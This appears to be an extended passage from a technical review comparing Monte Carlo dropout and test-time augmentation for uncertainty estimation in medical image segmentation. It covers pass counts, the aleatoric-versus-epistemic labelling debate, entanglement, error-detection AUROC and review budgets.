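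Smith and Ferrie combined the two methods on driving scenes, taking three dropout samples for each image and three for its horizontal flip, which gave six predictions. They pooled the results instead of splitting the variance. The combination improved calibration in some cases, but otherwise it mostly performed like a rough average of the separate methods, and the best single method was usually as good. The stronger reason to combine them is to find out what caused the predictions to disagree at a voxel.

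### Sampling error and the number of passes

Every measure so far is an estimate from a limited number of passes. If the passes are independent and each is equally likely to label a voxel as foreground or background, the standard error of the vote fraction is

√(0.5 × 0.5/T)

With T = 20, this standard error is about 0.11, so anywhere from 6 to 14 foreground votes would be unremarkable. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 passes. The mean probability at voxel B is only slightly more precise, with a standard error of 0.10 after 20 passes. Neighbouring voxels are predicted in the same passes, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. Noise in the map can therefore form smooth patches that look like anatomy, and blurring the map will not remove them.

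Rare disagreements between passes are easy to miss. If 5 per cent of dropout masks make a lesion disappear, the chance that no such mask appears is 36 per cent in 20 passes and 8 per cent in 50.

Entropy calculated from an estimated probability is also too low on average. Because h curves downwards, random errors in the estimate lower the entropy more than they raise it. The average shortfall is about 1/(2T) for vote entropy, or 0.025 with 20 passes, and about 0.020 for voxel B's predictive entropy. Expected entropy is a plain average and has no such bias, so mutual information is too low by the same amount as predictive entropy.

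When predictions vary little between passes, mutual information and variance are both too low by a fraction of about 1/T, where T is the number of passes. This is about 5 per cent with 20 passes and 17 per cent with six. The error hardly changes the ranking of voxels within a scan, but it makes maps computed from different numbers of passes hard to compare.

Ghoshal and colleagues propose a jackknife correction, originally for whole-image classification. It recomputes the entropy T times, leaving out one pass each time, and then combines the results:

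corrected entropy = T·H − (T − 1)·(mean of the leave-one-out entropies)

H is the uncorrected entropy. The printed formula has a plus sign, but the second term has to be subtracted. The correction needs no additional passes and removes most of the bias on average, though not necessarily at each voxel. For 10 foreground votes out of 20, it raises the vote entropy from 0.693 to 0.719, which is above the maximum possible value.

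Researchers commonly use 10 to 50 passes, according to Wong and colleagues, but they choose the number in different ways. Wang and colleagues chose it by segmentation accuracy, which is a weak test for an uncertainty map because most voxels are far from the threshold and their labels stop changing after a few passes. *On the Compactness, Efficiency, and Representation of 3D Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that 10 passes were enough for a good brain segmentation, but uses 100 for the uncertainty map it shows.

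*Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026) tests the uncertainty directly, using 10 to 100 passes and dropout rates from 0.2 to 0.6, and looks for the point where the average estimates stop changing much. This is closer to testing whether a map is stable, although an average can settle while single voxels remain noisy. Roy and colleagues compare whole maps, which is a better test of stability.

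More passes can also improve error detection. When Maganti and Gowda went from 6 to 50 dropout passes, the error-detection AUROC of the variance rose by 0.018 to 0.037 on their four datasets. A simple check for a new task is to compare two maps produced with different random seeds. If a region is bright in only one of them, T is too small for that region to be reliable.

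## Whether the two methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty

Knowing whether a method varies the network or the image does not settle whether the disagreement between its passes measures epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Researchers usually call the disagreement between Monte Carlo dropout passes epistemic because dropout varies the network, and many call the disagreement between test-time augmentation passes aleatoric because augmentation varies the image. The labels matter in practice because only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to collect more training scans.

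### The dispute over augmentation

Ayhan and Berens (2018) presented the spread of predictions over altered images as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues kept that interpretation when they extended the method to segmentation. The conference abstract *Estimating Uncertainty of a Deep Learning–Based Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* still uses the label "aleatoric" for the spread in predicted cancer risk across small crops and rotations of 1,269 mammography exams.

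Hu, Worrall and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Uncertainty Quantification for Segmentation with Multiple Annotations*, disagreed in a single sentence, concluding that Ayhan and Berens's method computes epistemic uncertainty because it treats augmentation as part of the approximate posterior. Kahl and colleagues later cited them as the source of the epistemic view. This overstates the role of Hu and colleagues, who did not test augmentation and got their epistemic estimate from a variant of dropout applied after the network's last convolution.

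They contributed more by showing how to check such claims. They defined a voxel's aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of its labels across experts. If three of four experts mark a voxel, the variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Normalised cross-correlation (NCC) can then compare the map of this variance with a predicted uncertainty map. NCC is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, even if their values differ in scale, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

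Wang and colleagues could not check whether uncertainty was higher where experts differ, because each of their scans had a single reference mask. For the fetal brains, one radiologist drew the outline and a senior colleague refined it where the two disagreed. Their experiments could therefore show only whether uncertainty was higher at errors.

### What an equivariant network shows

There is a simple argument against the aleatoric label. Suppose the network is equivariant to every transformation used in the passes:

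f(T_β(X)) = T_β(f(X))

If we leave noise aside for the moment and put this into Wang and colleagues' formula for a single pass, the transformation cancels:

y_t = T_βt(f(T_βt⁻¹(X))) = T_βt(T_βt⁻¹(f(X))) = f(X)

Every pass gives the same output, so the variance, the mutual information and the vote entropy are zero at every voxel.

Two of three experts might mark a voxel on a blurred edge as tumour. A network that has learned how experts differ gives that voxel a probability of 0.67. The expected entropy is 0.637, close to the maximum of 0.693, but the spread is zero because the network is equivariant and every pass gives 0.67. Equivariance removes the spread without changing the experts' disagreement. The spread therefore measures the network's inconsistency under the chosen transformations, while the image's ambiguity is reflected in the probability from each individual pass.

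Inconsistency can also be large where nothing is ambiguous. TotalSegmentator swapped the left and right kidneys when Rassekh mirrored the scans, although radiologists can easily tell which is which. Wang and colleagues assume in their model that the correct label map transforms in the same way as the image. If so, a prediction that differs from the original after being mapped back must be wrong, or at least badly calibrated, in at least one of the two orientations.

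Real networks are only roughly equivariant, and their predictions may still vary most at ambiguous voxels. If a flip raises every logit by 0.2, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.55, while a probability of 0.95 rises only to 0.96. The spread across augmentations can then correlate with expert disagreement simply because probabilities near 0.5 change more.

### The case for the aleatoric label

Wang and colleagues' best defence is that pose and noise are hidden properties of the acquisition. A second scan of the same patient would differ in position and noise, and the mask might differ too. No amount of training data can reveal which noise affected a particular scan, so this uncertainty fits the definition of aleatoric well.

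The defence works better for noise than for pose, because noise destroys information. Suppose tumour voxels have a brightness of 1 and background voxels a brightness of 0, both kinds are equally common, and the scanner adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best possible tumour probability for a voxel of brightness x is

p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−4(x − 0.5)))

At x = 0.5, changing the brightness by 0.1 in either direction moves this probability between 0.40 and 0.60. At x = 1, the same change moves it only between 0.83 and 0.92. So when the passes add noise, even an ideal classifier gives a larger spread at the more ambiguous voxel. However, one ordinary pass is enough to identify that voxel, because it gives probabilities of 0.50 and 0.88.

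Rotating an image does not destroy information, apart from the blur of interpolation. Knowing a fetus's orientation would not help locate a faint edge. Training on more rotated images, or using a rotation-equivariant network, would reduce the spread of predictions under rotation, so it is hard to call that spread irreducible. The spread may still indicate how much a measurement could change if the patient lay differently in the scanner, but "repeatability" describes this better than "aleatoric uncertainty".

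### An argument for the epistemic label

Kahl and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that test-time augmentation captures epistemic uncertainty instead. Suppose training with augmentation reduces the loss to zero. The network then gives each training image the same output under every transformation (after mapping back), so the mutual information between label and transformation is zero for every training image. If it is above zero for a new image, that image must differ from the training set. Adding the image to the training set and retraining would reduce its mutual information to zero. Since suitable training data can remove this uncertainty, it is epistemic by definition.

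The assumption of zero loss is too strong. Cross-entropy loss is zero only if the network gives the correct label a probability of 1 at every voxel, which is impossible when experts label the same voxel differently. Assuming the lowest achievable loss instead repairs the argument for flips and rotations. The best prediction for a voxel is then the share of experts who marked it, however the image is flipped or rotated. No real network quite reaches the lowest achievable loss, so predictions still vary somewhat across flips and rotations, even on training images.

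A positive spread across augmentations suggests that the image is unlike the training data, but zero spread does not rule this out, because a network can make the same wrong prediction for an unfamiliar lesion under every augmentation. The mutual information is then zero even though the network has not learned to segment such lesions. Longer training with flips can also lower the spread without data from new patients, so "epistemic" uncertainty here has to include failures to make full use of the data already available.

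### Testing the labels against experts and shifts

In the ValUES experiments, Kahl and colleagues tested both labels by comparing a single ordinary pass, Monte Carlo dropout with 10 passes, an ensemble of five networks, test-time augmentation and the stochastic segmentation network. On three-dimensional images, test-time augmentation used 16 passes, which covered the eight possible flips with and without added noise but did not include rotation or scaling.

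For dropout, ensembles and augmentation, they followed the usual practice of treating expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and mutual information as epistemic. They checked for aleatoric uncertainty using the normalized cross-correlation (NCC) with expert disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they used image-level AUROC to measure how well each score separated shifted images from familiar ones.

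Kahl and colleagues used the simulated spheres with three artificial experts, the lung nodules and a set of street scenes. Each of the 901 nodules had outlines from four experts. The nodule data had two shifts, one to non-solid nodules and one from benign to malignant nodules. For the street scenes, the networks trained on computer-game images and then segmented real photographs. The team made these scenes ambiguous by randomly switching five classes, such as "car", to a duplicate class a third of the time.

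If the measures separated the two kinds of uncertainty perfectly, the answers in the table would read yes, no, yes and no from top to bottom. (For the stochastic segmentation network, Kahl and colleagues swapped the two measures, because its samples are meant to imitate different experts.)

| Question | Spheres | Lung nodules | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the aleatoric measure follow expert disagreement? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
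| Does the epistemic measure follow expert disagreement? | No | Often | No |
| Does the epistemic measure detect shifted images? | Yes | Yes | Yes, except with dropout |
| Does the aleatoric measure detect shifted images? | Depends on the ambiguity in the data | Partly | Mostly not |

The next table compares augmentation with the other methods by how their uncertainty estimates correlate with expert disagreement. Each cell gives the NCC for expected entropy, then for mutual information. All the test images are similar to the training images, and the nodule images come from the experiment on solid and non-solid types.

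| Method | Spheres | Lung nodules | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.86 / 0.47 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 0.28 / −0.23 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.39 | 0.27 / −0.23 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.82 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.38 | 0.26 / −0.16 |

Expected entropy matches expert disagreement better than mutual information does for dropout, ensembles and test-time augmentation, and the pattern is nearly the same across the three. If disagreement between augmented passes measured ambiguity in the image, mutual information should have matched expert disagreement much better for augmentation than for the other two methods.

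The gap between the two measures is small on the nodules, especially for dropout. Experts disagreed about the nodules mostly at their borders, where predictions tend to vary for other reasons too. The gap is larger on the spheres, partly because their artificial experts leave a much wider ambiguous region.

In the sphere experiments, separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helped only when some images were ambiguous. Kahl and colleagues scored each image by its most uncertain small block of voxels. When neither the training nor the test images were ambiguous, expected entropy and mutual information from test-time augmentation both detected shifted images with an AUROC of 0.95. With blurred spheres in the training set, expected entropy fell to 0.83 and mutual information stayed at 0.94. When the familiar test images also included blurred spheres, mutual information still reached 0.92,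 but expected entropy fell to 0.44, worse than chance, because it tended to be higher for the familiar blurred spheres than for the unfamiliar objects.

Real nodules gave weaker results. For non-solid nodules, the AUROC of mutual information was 0.59 or 0.67 with augmentation, 0.65 or 0.72 with the ensemble, and 0.52 or 0.65 with dropout, depending on how the voxel values were combined into one score per image. There were only 20 non-solid nodules to detect, so the differences between methods are rough estimates. For malignant nodules, when images were scored by their most uncertain block, augmentation's expected entropy (0.87) and mutual information (0.86) performed almost equally.

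The methods differed most clearly on the street scenes. With uncertainty summed over each image, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.94 for augmentation and 0.90 for the ensemble, but only 0.51 for dropout. Augmentation, which supposedly measures aleatoric uncertainty, detected the shift well, while dropout, the standard epistemic method, performed at about chance level.

Kahl and colleagues conclude that test-time augmentation is best suited to modelling epistemic uncertainty. Their results are good evidence against calling the uncertainty it captures aleatoric, at least for flips and noise. The results are also relevant to Wang and colleagues' maps, because vote entropy, like mutual information, responds only to disagreement between passes, although Wang and colleagues' passes included rotation and scaling.

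### Which measure works for which task

Kahl and colleagues also compared the measures on five tasks, using the nodules and street scenes, to see whether one measure served every purpose. If one did, separating the two kinds of uncertainty would matter less.

| Task | Measure that worked best | Dropout and augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar images | Mutual information | Augmentation usually average or better |
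| Choosing images to label next | Mutual information, except for malignant nodules | Dropout strong on nodules |
| Detecting failed segmentations | Mutual information on nodules, expected entropy on street scenes | Augmentation close behind the ensemble |
| Calibration | Predictive entropy | Dropout near average or better |
| Expert disagreement | Expected entropy | Both behind the stochastic segmentation network |

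Predictive entropy was also consistently above average at detecting failures on familiar images. The ensemble was the most reliable method overall, and Kahl and colleagues recommend test-time augmentation as an alternative that needs less computation.

Of these tasks, choosing images to label is the closest to the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because the aim is to find new training data that would help. Kahl and colleagues added the most uncertain half of a pool of nodules to the training set and compared the result with a random choice. On non-solid nodules, choosing by mutual information improved the Dice score by 2 to 3 per cent more than random choice with dropout, and by 0.3 to 1.5 per cent more with augmentation. Most of these gains were no larger than about twice the variation between training runs, so they only weakly support the epistemic reading of either method. A more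 direct test of augmentation would be to use it in place of dropout in the experiment by Hauke and colleagues, who trained on increasing amounts of data and measured whether the spread shrank.

### Entanglement and epistemic collapse

When a measure meant for one kind of uncertainty also responds to the other, researchers call the two entangled. Christensen and colleagues studied this by pairing four ways of modelling ambiguity with five ways of handling uncertainty about the network. They modelled ambiguity with an ordinary network's probabilities or with one of three models that generate varied masks. The options for the network were dropout, an ensemble, two methods that sample weights collected near the end of training, and no epistemic component. An ordinary network with no epistemic component yields only one prediction, so 19 of the 20 pairs were usable.

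Several experts annotated each image in Christensen and colleagues' three datasets, which comprised 15,096 CT slices of lung nodules, 2,260 MRI slices of throat tumours and 1,345 photographs of the retina. The nodule images come from the same collection that Kahl and colleagues used, but Kahl and colleagues kept only nodules that all four experts had outlined. In Christensen and colleagues' set, up to three of the four masks for a slice can be empty, and the experts disagree mainly about whether a nodule is present.

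Christensen and colleagues summarise entanglement by comparing the measure that theory recommends for a task, with performance U_c, against the alternative, with performance U_i:

Δ = (arctan(U_c/U_i) − π/4)/(π/4)

If mutual information detects shifted images with an AUROC of 0.80 and expected entropy does so with 0.60, Δ is 0.18. It is 0 when the two perform equally and negative when the wrong measure performs better. The sign flips for calibration error, where lower is better. Δ does not measure statistical dependence directly, as they acknowledge, and a difficult task or a large network can also change it.

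The recommended measure performed best for most models and tasks. But if aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were not entangled, the ability to detect shifted images should depend mainly on the epistemic component. In all models except the ensembles, it also depended on how the model handled ambiguity. Ensembles had the most favourable values of Δ. For an ordinary network, the average rank out of 19 was between 4.8 and 6.4 with an ensemble and between 8.4 and 10.2 with dropout.

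In Christensen and colleagues' comparison, average mutual information stayed below a fifth of average expected entropy, even on shifted images. A likely cause is epistemic collapse, in which different versions of a network give almost the same prediction. The collapse was worse for dropout than for ensembles. Christensen and colleagues suggest that networks trained from different random starts differ more than versions drawn from one training run.

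They also cite work linking the collapse to larger networks, which fits the earlier example of 100 units sharing one signal, where losing any single unit hardly matters. Multiplying mutual information by a constant before adding it to expected entropy did not help. Small values matter less when images are ranked by mutual information alone, as long as the small differences put the images in the right order.

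Christensen and colleagues also object to how ValUES applied the decomposition. In the original theory, mutual information measures how much one would learn about the network's weights from the true label. If the weights are fixed, there is nothing to learn about them, so Christensen and colleagues see no formal basis for splitting such a model's uncertainty this way. Swapping the aleatoric and epistemic labels, as Kahl and colleagues did for the stochastic segmentation network, gave no clearer pattern in Christensen and colleagues' data.

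They did not test augmentation, which they list among the aleatoric methods, citing Ayhan and Berens. But the same reasoning applies, because augmented passes also share one set of weights. The mutual information is between the label and the transformation, and the Bayesian theory gives no reason to call it epistemic. The claim that it is epistemic therefore rests on Kahl and colleagues' separate argument about training data, which assumes nearly perfect training. The spread still detected shifted street scenes, and that result is useful even without a posterior.

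Their criticism of the street scenes is also fair. Random switching between "car" and a duplicate label follows a fixed rule that someone could program into the network's last layer, whereas doubt about a tumour's edge depends on the image. The street scenes are therefore weaker evidence on ambiguity than the nodules and the simulated spheres, though they remain a realistic test of shift.

### Limits of the entropy measures

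The usual labels, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", would be inexact even with perfect samples from the posterior. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) show in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information, which is usually labelled epistemic uncertainty, measures conflict between predictions more than ignorance.

If nothing is known about a voxel, so that every foreground probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum. Yet mutual information is only 0.19, while expected entropy is 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 when half the passes give a probability of 0 and the other half give 1, even though more is known in this case, namely that the voxel is not ambiguous. Predictive entropy is 0.69 in both cases.

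Expected entropy has a related fault, because it is averaged over the network's current posterior. In the state of complete ignorance it is 0.50 regardless of the image. The true value is 0.20 if 95 per cent of experts would mark the voxel and 0.69 if they would split evenly. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and limited knowledge can be mistaken for ambiguity.

Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share a scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even though the experts already disagree. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the difference is at best a lower bound on the true ambiguity.

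Their classification experiments showed the same problem. They trained ensembles and another approximate Bayesian method on increasing shares of two standard image collections. The ambiguity of the images stayed the same, but expected entropy started high and fell with more data in three of four cases. When they trained on tall and wide rectangles and then tested on irregular polygons, both measures rose for the ensemble, but almost all of the increase for the other method was in mutual information, so the split depended on the method as well as the data. They did not test dropout or augmentation, but the problem with expected entropy follows from its formula and applies to any set of passes.

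*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites this criticism but still describes the entropy-based approach as arguably the most common one. Researchers have proposed alternatives, including using sets of probability distributions instead of a single one, but Wimmer and colleagues point out that these do not necessarily make the two types of uncertainty easier to separate.

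### Labels the evidence supports

It is always accurate to describe the spread in Monte Carlo dropout as "disagreement between dropout passes". Calling it "epistemic" is defensible because that is what the method is meant to approximate, and Hauke and colleagues' finding that the spread falls with more training data supports the label. The near-chance result on street scenes is a good reason not to treat a low value as evidence that training prepared the network well for the image. Expected entropy can be called "aleatoric" only loosely, and the case for doing so is strongest when the network was trained on several experts' masks and the new scan resembles the training scans.

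The safest description of what test-time augmentation measures is "sensitivity to the chosen transformations". The MONAI documentation similarly recommends the method for "observing the network's dependency on the applied random transforms", as well as for uncertainty. The evidence does not support calling the spread of predictions under flips or rotations aleatoric. That label has some justification under added noise, because noise hides real information. "Epistemic" fits the ValUES results better, but those results cover only flips and noise, and a network that makes the same error under every transformation can show no spread.

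Labelling a map "mutual information over eight flips, with and without noise" is clumsier than labelling it "epistemic uncertainty", but the longer label shows what varied between the passes and is accurate whichever side of the dispute is right.

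## Which method finds segmentation errors better

Someone who only wants to find errors in a mask can ignore the dispute over labels and ask whether wrong voxels get higher uncertainty than correct ones, how many passes that takes, and whether one ordinary pass would do as well.

### An early comparison on MRI

Wang and colleagues trained each network once, with augmentation and with dropout at a rate of 0.5. They segmented the same test images using one ordinary pass, dropout passes, augmented passes, and passes that combined dropout and augmentation. The test sets were 1,180 fetal brain slices from 16 patients, with 20 passes each, and 50 brain tumour cases, with 40 passes each. The table gives the U-Net's mean Dice score, multiplied by 100.

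| Prediction | Fetal brains | Brain tumours |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary pass | 91.93 | 88.43 |
| Dropout | 92.00 | 88.52 |
| Augmentation | 92.88 | 89.41 |
| Both | 92.90 | 89.60 |

Test-time augmentation raised the score by about one point and Monte Carlo dropout by less than 0.1. Adding dropout to test-time augmentation made no significant difference. The methods ranked in the same order in the other networks tested and in networks trained without augmentation.

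A better mask does not imply a better uncertainty map, so Wang and colleagues also grouped the voxels by vote entropy and calculated the error rate in each group. The error rate rose steeply even at low entropy with dropout, and more slowly with augmentation. Augmentation therefore produced fewer confident errors, meaning wrong voxels on which nearly all passes agreed. On the tumours, dropout's error rate barely changed once the entropy exceeded 0.2. With 40 passes, this range includes every voxel with three or more dissenting votes, so a voxel with a 37–3 split was about as likely to be wrong as one with an even split. In their example images, dropout mostly marked the outline of the segmentation as uncertain, while augmentation also marked whole regions that the network had wrongly included or left out.

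This is decent evidence that augmentation is better, but curves and examples do not give a figure for the difference that can be compared across studies. Each scan also has only one reference mask, so some of the "errors" at the edges may be voxels that another radiologist would have labelled as the network did.

### Equal numbers of passes

Maganti and Gowda compared dropout and test-time augmentation by their AUROC for detecting segmentation errors. They used four public collections of colour images: DRIVE (20 test images) and FIVES (160) for blood vessels in the retina, ISIC 2018 (519) for skin lesions, and Kvasir-SEG (200) for polyps in the bowel. On each collection, both methods used the same trained network and the same number of passes (two, four or six). Dropout acted in several layers, and augmentation used geometric transformations. They calculated the AUROC for each image, once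 with the variance across passes and once with mutual information, then averaged over images.

Test-time augmentation found segmentation errors better than Monte Carlo dropout in all 24 comparisons (four datasets × three numbers of passes × two measures). Its AUROC was higher by 0.035 on average, and every confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. The difference was between 0.047 and 0.065 on skin lesions and polyps, but only between 0.004 and 0.019 on retinal vessels.

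Augmentation came out ahead in all 24 comparisons, but these amount to something closer to four independent trials, because the six comparisons on each dataset share one trained network and one set of test images and so tend to agree. Maganti and Gowda ran several further checks, which mostly support the result. Augmentation stayed ahead in all 24 comparisons when they averaged over ten fresh sets of dropout masks, and again when they switched to a different architecture on each dataset. The choice of transformations mattered little. When they paired every subset of the transformations with every dropout run, augmentation was ahead in 2,342 of 2,480 pairings.

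Retraining the network made more difference. With new random seeds on DRIVE, augmentation was ahead in 15 of 18 comparisons, only 10 of them statistically significant, and the average gap was 0.009, which would hardly matter to anyone using the maps. The training was not repeated on the other three datasets. The gap might be more stable there, because it was much larger to begin with on two of them.

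### More dropout passes, and ensembles

Dropout can always draw another mask, while test-time augmentation soon runs out of exact flips and rotations. A comparison with equal numbers of passes misses this advantage, so Maganti and Gowda also compared six augmented passes with 50 dropout passes and with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the AUROC of mutual information.

| Dataset | 6 dropout passes | 50 dropout passes | 6 augmented passes | Ensemble of 5 |
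|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIVE (vessels) | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.799 |
| FIVES (vessels) | 0.859 | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| Kvasir-SEG (polyps) | 0.864 | 0.889 | 0.911 | 0.907 |

With 50 passes, dropout matched augmentation on DRIVE and overtook it on FIVES. On skin lesions and polyps, 50 dropout passes still did worse than four augmented passes, which reached about 0.864 and 0.899 respectively. Sampling error cannot explain this gap. Disagreement between dropout passes is less closely related to the segmentation errors on these two datasets.

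The ensemble was significantly better than augmentation on FIVES and skin lesions, significantly worse on DRIVE, and not significantly different on polyps. DRIVE had only 16 training images, which may have left the five networks with similar mistakes, though this is a guess. Kahl and colleagues ranked the ensemble as the most reliable method and augmentation as the alternative that needs less compute, which fits three of the four datasets.

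### Where the dropout layers are

The position of the dropout layers matters as much as the number of passes. Maganti and Gowda found that dropout only in the output head, the last part of the network, did worse than dropout in several layers in every matched comparison. Dropout only in the deepest layers was often better than either. Augmentation beat dropout in all 72 comparisons across the different positions, by margins ranging from 0.004 to 0.250.

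That range explains much of the larger gap that Maganti reported in April 2026. On the 20 DRIVE test images, six augmented passes reached an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.722 for 30 dropout passes and 0.833 for an ensemble of five. The network was a U-Net with dropout applied only just before the final layer, at a rate of 0.3. The two methods also used different uncertainty measures, mutual information for dropout and variance for augmentation.

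The dropout AUROC of 0.722 is unstable. A separate experiment in the same paper gives 0.838 with 30 dropout passes and 0.811 with only five. The Dice scores in the two experiments also differ (0.763 and 0.791), so the 0.722 and 0.838 probably come from different training runs. When Maganti split the training images in five different ways, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. The later gap of 0.016 between the two methods is a much better estimate than 0.159. It was measured on the same test images, with dropout in several layers and mutual information as the uncertainty measure for both methods.

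*Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation* (Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues, 2019) compared single networks, 50-pass dropout and ensembles on MRI scans of the brain, heart and prostate. Ensembles were better calibrated than dropout in every task, which is a reason to consider an ensemble. Maganti also cites the paper as support, describing it as a comparison of dropout and augmentation on brain tumours, but its experiments did not include augmentation and have no bearing on it.

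Maganti argues that augmentation does better because errors in vessel segmentation cluster at edges and thin tips. Rotating the image changes how a thin vessel lines up with the network's filters, so the prediction changes where errors are common, whereas dropout tends to disturb whole neighbourhoods. The later work offers some support for this. On the thinnest vessels in FIVES, the AUROC of the variance was 0.568 with dropout and 0.719 with augmentation. However, the largest overall gaps were on skin lesions and polyps, which have few thin parts, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

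Two dropout masks at a rate of 0.3 have about half of the units active in common. Maganti also argues, incorrectly, that this overlap makes 30 passes amount to fewer than 30 independent samples. Each mask is a fresh random draw, so the passes are independent however much the masks overlap. The overlap does limit how far apart the predictions can be, and more passes cannot fix that.

### What one pass already finds

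Both methods also have to beat a score that costs nothing extra. With two classes, the entropy of one ordinary pass ranks pixels by how close their probability p is to 0.5. The highest class probability and the margin between the two classes give the same ranking, because they too depend only on the distance d = |p − 0.5|:

highest probability = 0.5 + d, margin = 2d, entropy = h(0.5 + d)

In a two-class task, the highest class probability and the margin between the two class probabilities rise as a pixel's predicted foreground probability moves away from 0.5, while the entropy falls. For example, a pixel with a foreground probability of 0.3 has a highest probability of 0.7, a margin of 0.4 and an entropy of 0.611. A pixel at 0.8 has a highest probability of 0.8, a margin of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.500, so it is less uncertain by all three scores. Because the scores always rank pixels in the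 same order of uncertainty, they give the same AUROC.

Maganti and Gowda compared the spread of augmented predictions with a score that needs no extra passes, using nine combinations of dataset and network. The spread had the higher AUROC in seven of them, by a small margin on average, and the other score was better in the remaining two. On DRIVE, the best measure from repeated passes beat the best probability-based score by 0.022, which is less than the difference that moving the dropout layers can make.

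The score that Maganti and Gowda describe as available without extra inference may have used extra passes in these tests. One of their analyses gives it an AUROC of 0.817 for dropout and 0.823 for augmentation, and the difference suggests that averaged passes entered the calculation somewhere. If so, the comparison shows how much the spread across passes adds to their mean, and a true single pass might do slightly worse. Maganti's April study doesn't settle the question. It lists the single pass at an AUROC of 0.500, which is what a constant score would get, so Maganti evidently treated one pass as having no uncertainty.

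### Pixels on which two observers disagree

A second person also outlined the vessels in the DRIVE test images. The two observers' masks have a Dice score of only 0.788. They disagree on 5.3 per cent of the pixels, and nearly 92 per cent of those lie within two pixels of a vessel's edge. Maganti and Gowda used the second observer's mask as the reference and calculated the AUROC separately for different parts of the images. The last column uses the averaged augmented predictions.

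| Pixels | Dropout, mutual information | Augmentation, mutual information | Closeness to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.823 |
| Observers agree | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.901 |
| Within two pixels of an edge | 0.708 | 0.710 | 0.732 |
| Thinnest vessels | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.621 |
| Observers disagree | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 |

Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation find segmentation errors equally well over all pixels. Augmentation is clearly better only on the thinnest vessels, where dropout does no better than chance.

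Of the three scores, the one that needs no extra computation is the worst over whole images but the best near edges and on thin vessels. The advantage of the spread must therefore come from other comparisons, such as ranking pixels near an edge above pixels far from one. The spread seems to help more with locating the difficult parts of an image than with finding the wrong pixels within them. This result comes from 20 images and one task, so it needs repeating, but it is a reason to look at both maps.

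No score could do well for both observers on the disputed pixels in the last row, so the results there don't count against the three scores. One observer labels each of these pixels vessel and the other labels it background, so the network's label agrees with exactly one of them. Switching the reference observer therefore swaps the errors and the correct labels. For a fixed segmentation, the two AUROCs must add up to 1, so a score well above 0.5 for one observer would be equally far below 0.5 for the other. Here, 0.473 against the second observer means 0.527 against the first.

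Uncertainty can show where observers are likely to disagree. Maganti and Gowda used mutual information to predict which pixels observers disagreed on, with an AUROC of 0.813 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.817 for test-time augmentation.

### Review budgets

AUROC compares all pairs of wrong and correct pixels, but a reader has time to check only some of the image. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 60 of them wrong, and the reader checks the 200 most uncertain ones. If these include 48 of the errors, the reader finds 80 per cent of the errors by checking 20 per cent of the pixels. The other 12 errors are among the 800 unchecked pixels, so the error rate there is 1.5 per cent, which is 75 per cent lower than the original 6 per cent. Checking 200 pixels at random would find about 20 per cent of the errors and leave the error rate among the unchecked pixels at about 6 per cent.

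Maganti and Gowda tested nine combinations of dataset and network. With this budget, the spread of dropout passes captured 58 to 81 per cent of the errors, while the spread of augmented passes captured 78 to 93 per cent. Augmentation captured more errors in all nine combinations. The largest difference was for a U-Net on polyps, where augmentation captured 92.5 per cent and dropout 58 per cent.

Better use of the same passes can close much of this gap. Maganti and Gowda trained a small model on the errors in held-out images to predict from the uncertainty, the confidence and the surrounding pixels whether a pixel was wrong. On the polyps, it raised dropout's capture from 58 to 87 per cent and augmentation's from 92.5 to 94. Maganti's April study used a simpler rule that needs no training and multiplies the uncertainty u by the closeness of the mean probability to 0.5:

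s = u · (1 − 2|p̄ − 0.5|)

With a budget of 10 per cent, ranking by dropout uncertainty alone reduced the error rate by 14.7 per cent, and ranking by s reduced it by 38.6 per cent. The same rule with augmentation gave a 43.2 per cent reduction. Using the mean probability as well in the ranking removed most of dropout's deficit, even where dropout was weakest.

A higher AUROC does not guarantee a higher capture. When Maganti and Gowda compared augmentation with the free score, one method had the higher AUROC and the other had the higher capture in four of the nine combinations. AUROC rises when pixels far below the cut-off are ordered correctly, but their order does not change what the reader sees.

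The unit of review also matters, because people check regions rather than single pixels. A block of 16 × 16 pixels uses 256 pixels of the review budget even if its only error is a thin strip along one side. For the U-Net on polyps, dropout's error capture was 46 per cent with fixed blocks and 80 per cent with the most uncertain 16-pixel patches. On DRIVE, moving from single pixels to larger units changed the top-ranked method in 63 per cent of the settings tested, and looking for one kind of error, such as false positives, changed it in 57 per cent. These rankings include all the methods in the study, so the percentages do not show how often dropout overtook augmentation. Because the rankings change this often, pixel-level AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a method when reviewers work region by region.

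All of these figures hold only if the reader corrects every error in the part sent for review. No readers took part in either study, and reviewing 20 per cent of a three-dimensional scan with millions of voxels may be unrealistic.

### Driving scenes

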